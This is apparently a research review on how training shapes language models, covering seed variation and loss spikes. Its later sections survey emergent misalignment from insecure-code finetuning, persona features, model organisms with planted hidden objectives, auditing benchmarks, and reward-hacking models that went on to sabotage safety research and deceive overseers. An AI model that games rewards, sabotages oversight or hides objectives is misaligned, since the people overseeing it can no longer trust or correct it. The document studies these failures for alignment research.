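Ablating part of a finished model shows whether that model uses the part, while retraining without it shows whether the task can be learned without it, and the two tests can give very different results. Singh and colleagues ran both on the eight heads in their model's second layer. In the finished model, removing any head but the strongest had almost no effect, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. They then retrained the model eight times, each time with only a different one of these heads active throughout. Each version learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full model. Having several heads therefore speeds up learning, even though neither the task nor the finished model needs all of them.

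Ablation can also make a part look more necessary for a task than it is. For example, networks can do almost as well when trained without the later blocks in Tian's chromosome-labelling networks or the massive activations in Llama-2. Chen and colleagues compare some such parts to the human tailbone. A habit that helped early in training may no longer be useful, but other parts may have adapted to it and malfunction when a researcher removes it.

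| | Retraining without the part succeeds | Retraining without the part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation does harm | The finished model depends on the part, but the task doesn't require it | The finished model depends on the part, and learning may require it |
| Ablation does no harm | The part is dispensable, or others can replace it | The part may help mainly during learning |

If even one network retrained without a part succeeds at a task, that proves the task doesn't require the part. Failure is less conclusive, because the network might have succeeded with another seed, a lower learning rate or more time. But even success doesn't show how the original model works, because the retrained one may have found a different method.

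### Different models from the same recipe

Retraining also produces unintended differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples. They scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and any two copies gave the same answer to about 93% of the questions.

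McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models would classify "the doctor visited the lawyer" as not implying "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The worst models had apparently learned to label the second sentence as implied whenever it reused words from the first. This shortcut works on most of the standard test, so that test didn't reveal it.

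None of these runs had failed by the usual measure, so a researcher who examined just one might have taken its strategy for the normal one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later reported that the models that relied on the shortcut and those that generalised better lie in separate basins of the loss, so the two groups differ in more than their scores on one test. Averaging the weights of models in the same basin doesn't raise the loss much, but averaging across basins does.

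Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in small networks that perform clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The networks represent each number as a point on a circle. Some add the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines. Others take the midpoint between the two points, which for angles α and β is

midpoint = cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

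The direction of the midpoint gives the answer, but if the numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. The strength of these networks' answers therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and this dependence reveals their method. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that small changes to the design or the starting weights could determine which algorithm a network learned, and that some networks used several at once.

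Sometimes the random seed determines whether a network acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines whether networks that learn addition can add longer numbers than those they trained on. At many model sizes, the seeds split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. If 30% of seeds score 95 and the rest score 5, the average is 32, even though no seed scores close to that. A developer who trains one model of each size may also see a sudden jump in scores simply because the larger model's seed was in the high group.

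Some of the measured variation between seeds is luck, because a finite test happens to favour some models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much variation would remain on an unlimited test. It used 1,000 runs each of BERT-base and the larger BERT-large on a paraphrase-recognition task. The standard deviation of BERT-base's error rate was 0.80 points on the actual test and an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited one. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Squaring these figures to get variances suggests that about 7% of the measured variance would remain for BERT-base and 86% for BERT-large.

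### How similar are normal runs?

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten seeds of each of five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size generally reached similar scores and improved on a similar schedule. In every size, useful answers began to appear after about 1,000 steps, close to the point at which other researchers had seen induction heads form.

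The seeds agreed less on individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement were 25%, two models with this κ would give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Models with similar scores can therefore answer many questions differently, even when all the runs look normal.

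Some specialised parts seem to recur across training runs. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, two heads began to attend to the clarifying word at about the time the model got better at telling the meanings apart. Ablating the heads they identified harmed this ability. The researchers reproduced the developmental analysis across all the model's seeds, which suggests that the finding isn't peculiar to one run.

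The evidence for universality is mixed. Scores, learning schedules and some types of attention head are fairly consistent across seeds, but individual answers, strategies on unusual inputs and even whole algorithms can differ. Similar test scores are therefore weak evidence that two models share a particular mechanism.

### What loss spikes reveal

Van der Wal and colleagues checked 50 Pythia runs for final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for the model's size, and found only two, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training. If spikes and unusual scores were unrelated, the chance that the same two runs would have both is 1 in 1,225. They are almost certainly connected, but an earlier problem could have caused both.

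Google's developers were better able to investigate the cause of loss spikes when they trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, in 2022. When one occurred, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The spike did not return, which suggested that the skipped data had caused it. To test this, they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, and again saw no spike. They concluded that a spike requires both particular data and a model in a particular state.

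The Allen Institute for AI learned more about both factors while developing OLMo 2, a language model it released in late 2024. Its researchers found that documents with long stretches of repeated tokens tended to set off spikes, and that filtering them out made spikes rarer. They also found that the model's state contributed to spikes, because weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking the weights, had made the token embeddings small. The next layers normalise their input, so halving an embedding doubles the effect of any small change to it. Very small embeddings therefore produce large and unstable weight adjustments. The researchers stopped applying weight decay to the embeddings, which kept them from shrinking.

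Weight decay also shrinks embeddings in runs without spikes, so a run that looks healthy can have the same weakness that the spikes exposed. Glitch tokens similarly expose gaps in a model that otherwise works well. Repeated text triggers the spikes, but avoiding it doesn't remove the weakness.

### Finding out why a run failed

A single failed run is weak evidence about what caused the failure because it usually differs from successful runs in several ways. Even the Pythia runs differ in their initial weights and data order, so the two outliers can't show which of these matters. Researchers could find out by training one model with an outlier's initial weights and a normal run's data order, and another with the reverse. If the spikes appeared only in runs with the outlier's data order, the initial weights would be an unlikely cause.

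Developers often change much more than the seed between runs. Suppose a run fails after they raise the learning rate, add new data and enlarge the model. If a run with the old settings succeeds, they still can't tell which change caused the failure, or whether all three were necessary. Restoring only the old learning rate is more informative, though that run may still succeed by luck if only some seeds fail.

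Restarting from a shared checkpoint allows a closer comparison because the runs have the same history up to that point. Researchers can continue one copy unchanged and alter a single setting in another. The copies will drift apart even if the change is unimportant, so researchers also need several continuations that differ only trivially, such as in the order of the next few batches. If these vary as much as the altered run does, the setting may have had no effect. Repeating the comparison from several checkpoints would show whether any effect depends on the model's state, as it did with PaLM.

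Researchers can also leave some or all of an unstable run out of their analysis. Chen and colleagues planned to train BERT for a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, because training did not remain numerically stable for all seeds after that. This was a sensible way to keep the seeds comparable, but it limits their conclusions to the stable part of training. If researchers discard whole runs for the same reason, the remaining ones will make normal training look more uniform than it is.

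## What do misaligned models show about ordinary ones?

In 2025 several groups found that training a finished model to do one harmful thing can also make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. A popular explanation is that the training strengthens something ordinary models already contain. If so, researchers can learn about ordinary models from misaligned ones, much as neuropsychologists learned about normal memory from H.M.

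### Insecure code and praise for dictators

Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole but doesn't mention the hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

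Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The rate was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how far the misalignment spreads, because nobody could have chosen those 48 questions for their results.

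In the control experiment, the user asked for the same vulnerable code to use in a computer security course. Training on these examples produced little misalignment, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the exchange implies about the assistant, which harms an unsuspecting user in the original examples but does as the user asks in the control.

Nadaf did not find this contrast in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Nadaf did find the contrast with a more sensitive measure. The first weight adjustment pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly when the code was for an unsuspecting user.

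### A character the model already knows

Language models learn from text by and about all kinds of people, including villains, and learning what each kind of character tends to say helps them predict this text. Later training selects one character, the helpful assistant. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes how this idea, called the persona selection model, explains Betley's result. An assistant that slips security holes into code is probably malicious or sarcastic in general, so training on such examples strengthens those traits in all of the model's behavior.

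If this is right, researchers should be able to find the representation in a model that hasn't yet had the harmful training. Strengthening it in that model should produce the behaviour, and removing it from a misaligned model should reverse the behaviour.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a representation in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that finds features, each corresponding to one direction in the residual stream. Their procedure had three steps:

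1. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary pre-training text, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o as it wrote, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the text incoherent.

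The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad data. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues also caused misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Since a score carries much less information than a written example, they take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the training draws on a representation the model already has.

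Runjin Chen and colleagues started with the intact model. From a description of a trait, such as being evil, they generated prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that bring out its opposite. They then calculated

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how developers can use these vectors to monitor a trait or change it while the model runs. Chen and colleagues found that narrow harmful training shifts a model's character along these same vectors.

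Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues instead derived a direction from models that were already misaligned. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice gave similar directions, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another. This suggests that different kinds of harmful training change a model in a similar way, but not that the direction had any role before that training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds that similar directions don't show whether the same components produce the behaviour.

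| | Found before the harmful training? | Does adding it to an intact model produce the behaviour? | Does taking it away reverse the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature | Yes, but chosen by comparing models before and after | Yes | Subtracting it suppresses misalignment |
| Persona vectors | Yes | Yes, for the chosen trait | Subtracting them weakens the trait |
| Shared direction | No | Yes | Yes, in some other misaligned models too |

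If adding a feature to an intact model produces a behaviour, the feature is sufficient for that behaviour, given the rest of the network. This doesn't show what the feature does in ordinary use. The toxic persona feature probably helps GPT-4o predict what unpleasant characters will say. We shouldn't infer that every assistant has a malicious self that its training holds back. That would resemble the "suppressor" mistake that Gregory warned about.

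### Adding and removing the character

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. They compared each misaligned model with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject, so that features responding only to the subject would cancel out. From the features that differed most, they chose about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested misbehaviour or its opposite. About a fifth of these produced misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Random features from the same lists almost never had this effect, so the misalignment doesn't come merely from adding a feature.

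Subtracting the features worked less reliably. It reduced misalignment to about 1% for one feature in Gemma 2, but it did not consistently reverse misalignment for the features that were best at producing it in Gemma 2 and Qwen. A feature can therefore be enough to cause misalignment even if the harmful training works mainly through something else.

Nadaf tried removing the representation during the harmful training. To find it, Nadaf gave the intact Qwen model the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. The differences for four unrelated topics lay largely along the same few directions, which Nadaf fixed before the harmful training.

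| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful training only | 27.7% |
| Harmful training, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Harmful training, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No harmful training, with the persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

This is the strongest evidence that the harmful training depends on something already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have lost the ability to represent any bad character. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by about a third. Misalignment seems to require these directions to form, but much of it may persist without them afterwards. These results come from one model, which had already learned to act as an assistant, so they can't show whether the representation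 formed during pre-training.

The method of removal also matters. In an experiment described by Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt constantly pushed a smaller model away from a persona direction during harmful training. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because the training compensated for the push. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's networks also adapted to early damage.

### Bad examples without training

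Ordinary models can show the same behaviour without any change to their weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight pieces of risky financial advice in a model's prompt before an unrelated question. When the prompt presented the advice as the assistant's own earlier answers, 32% of the model's scored replies were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when it presented the same text as documents. Dangerous sports advice gave similar results.

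This shows that an unmodified model can already produce such answers. It also suggests that harmful content has little effect unless it appears to come from the assistant. Vetter and colleagues found something similar in training. They trained models on web pages that strongly activate the persona features, such as stories about villains. The models often became incoherent but rarely misaligned. The researchers then had another model write questions and answers based on the same pages. Models trained on these gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with incoherence below 10%. Questions and answers based on random pages had less effect.

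Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful training may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. They also raise the possibility that something about text written by language models makes it more effective.

### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads the way any other learned behavior does, mostly to questions that resemble the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the training examples. They then grouped the questions by distance and averaged each group's scores for evil answers after harmful training. Groups closer to the training examples tended to have higher scores, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and score across 12 combinations of model and data.

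The direction that Soligo and colleagues found also proved less general than it had seemed. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In an OLMo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical direction lowered it to 1.3%. The similarity between the advice-trained models may partly reflect the format of their training data.

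Li and colleagues also compared harmful training with instructing a model to be evil. After harmful training, the quality of the answers depended strongly on distance in all four models they tested. With the instruction, the average correlation was only −0.08, and they conclude that harmful training doesn't install a general evil persona. But the correlation differed greatly between models. It was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in OLMo, where the instruction produced almost the same pattern as the training.

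These results count against a complete switch to an evil character. They are compatible with the weaker claim that training strengthens existing features, more in some contexts than in others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before harmful training help predict how it will answer particular questions afterwards. We would expect this under either account.

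Another possibility is that the training damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models answered questionnaires less consistently when playing a role, and chose extreme answers more often. In one large model, the internal representations of different characters also differed along fewer dimensions. The same training could also strengthen a malicious character, and the paper presents the damage as only one aspect of emergent misalignment.

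### How solid are the measurements?

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) accept that this research has produced real findings but argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judging models and slightly different rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material. Its coherent answers were misaligned 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet humour and similar subjects.

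A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything malicious. The rates of 17% to 35% that Vetter and colleagues found are harder to explain this way, especially because the copies trained on good advice had rates below 1%.

Some results about recovery are less certain. Wang and colleagues misaligned a model by training it on insecure code, then almost eliminated the misalignment with fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which suggests the change was shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports an equally fast recovery after training on good financial advice, and the model then resisted a second round of harmful training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

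The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), posted in November, addresses some of these problems. It pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and also reports changes in ability and coherence. The paper still describes the cause of emergent misalignment as contested.

### Are model organisms too easy to read?

Model organisms may be a poor guide to models that become misaligned without anyone intending it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly trained models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and the one it came from on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the difference in their activations. When they added this difference to the trained model's activations as it wrote, it produced text like its training data. For instance, a model trained on risky financial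 advice began recommending high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An automated investigator with access to these differences identified at least the general subject of the training in 91% of the models. Investigators that could only chat with the models did so in at most 39%. The traces probably arise because all the training examples share a theme, so the model can reduce its loss by keeping that theme active all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

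This is a serious problem for tests of interpretability tools, since a tool that works on a narrowly trained model organism may fail on a fault that arose naturally. It matters less for the claim that ordinary models already represent bad characters. Nadaf's directions and Chen's persona vectors come from models that had received no harmful training, so traces of such training can't explain them.

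In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily a model's quirks can be detected. They planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four interpretability techniques still detected the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Detection was often harder in models that acquired the quirk during a more realistic training stage than in those trained on it afterwards. The method that made detection easiest varied with the quirk, model and technique, so researchers can't simply correct for the method.

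### Finding a planted objective

Defenders of model organisms can reply that natural faults are a poor test of an investigator, because nobody knows the right answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a fault themselves by giving a model a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the programs that grade answers during training. They asked teams who didn't know the objective to find out what was wrong with the model. Teams succeeded, in part by inspecting the model's internal features.

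One success shows that such an audit can work, but not how often. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on 56 models, each built with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator chatted with each model and named ten possible behaviours. It found the right one 35.5% of the time, or 58% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts.

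Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but helped much less with models trained on examples of it. Tools that examine a model's internals raised success from 40% to 47% in one group of document-trained models and made almost no difference in models trained on examples. It is therefore hard to extend Marks and colleagues' result to other planted objectives, and even harder to extend it to natural ones.

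Some researchers are trying to make model organisms more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes training them to meet several criteria at once, including how natural their activations look. Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about model organisms and recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

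Reward hacking is a more realistic case. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The researchers gave them no examples of sabotage or harmful reasoning during this stage of training, but did describe the available cheats in the instructions.

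Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable mostly prevented the wider misalignment, even though the model still cheated. Similarly, in Betley's control, giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code largely removed the effect.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results in Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from telling the model that cheating was acceptable, so that benefit may depend on the model or the tasks.

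Jose and Stastny then tried to change what reward hacking implied before the model learned to do it. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards, it described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But once it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

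This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model becomes misaligned because of what cheating implies about its character. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model said without removing an older association between cheating and bad behaviour. In support, they found that when documents linked reward hacking to ethical views it had not previously been associated with, models that cheated did come to express those views. The character account can therefore explain the result only if what a model says about cheating is a poor guide to what the model associates with cheating.

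The cheating can begin by accident. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that models could learn reward hacking when just 1% of their training examples contained it. Later reinforcement learning strengthened the behavior and spread it to other kinds of task.

Wang and colleagues directly link these cases to the narrow ones. They trained models to cheat on real coding problems and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no misaligned answers on their main test. Even so, the toxic persona feature was more active than before training. This is only a correlation, and the feature might respond to cheating without causing the deception. Researchers could test this by subtracting the feature from models that learned to cheat and checking whether they deceive less than when random features of similar strength are subtracted.
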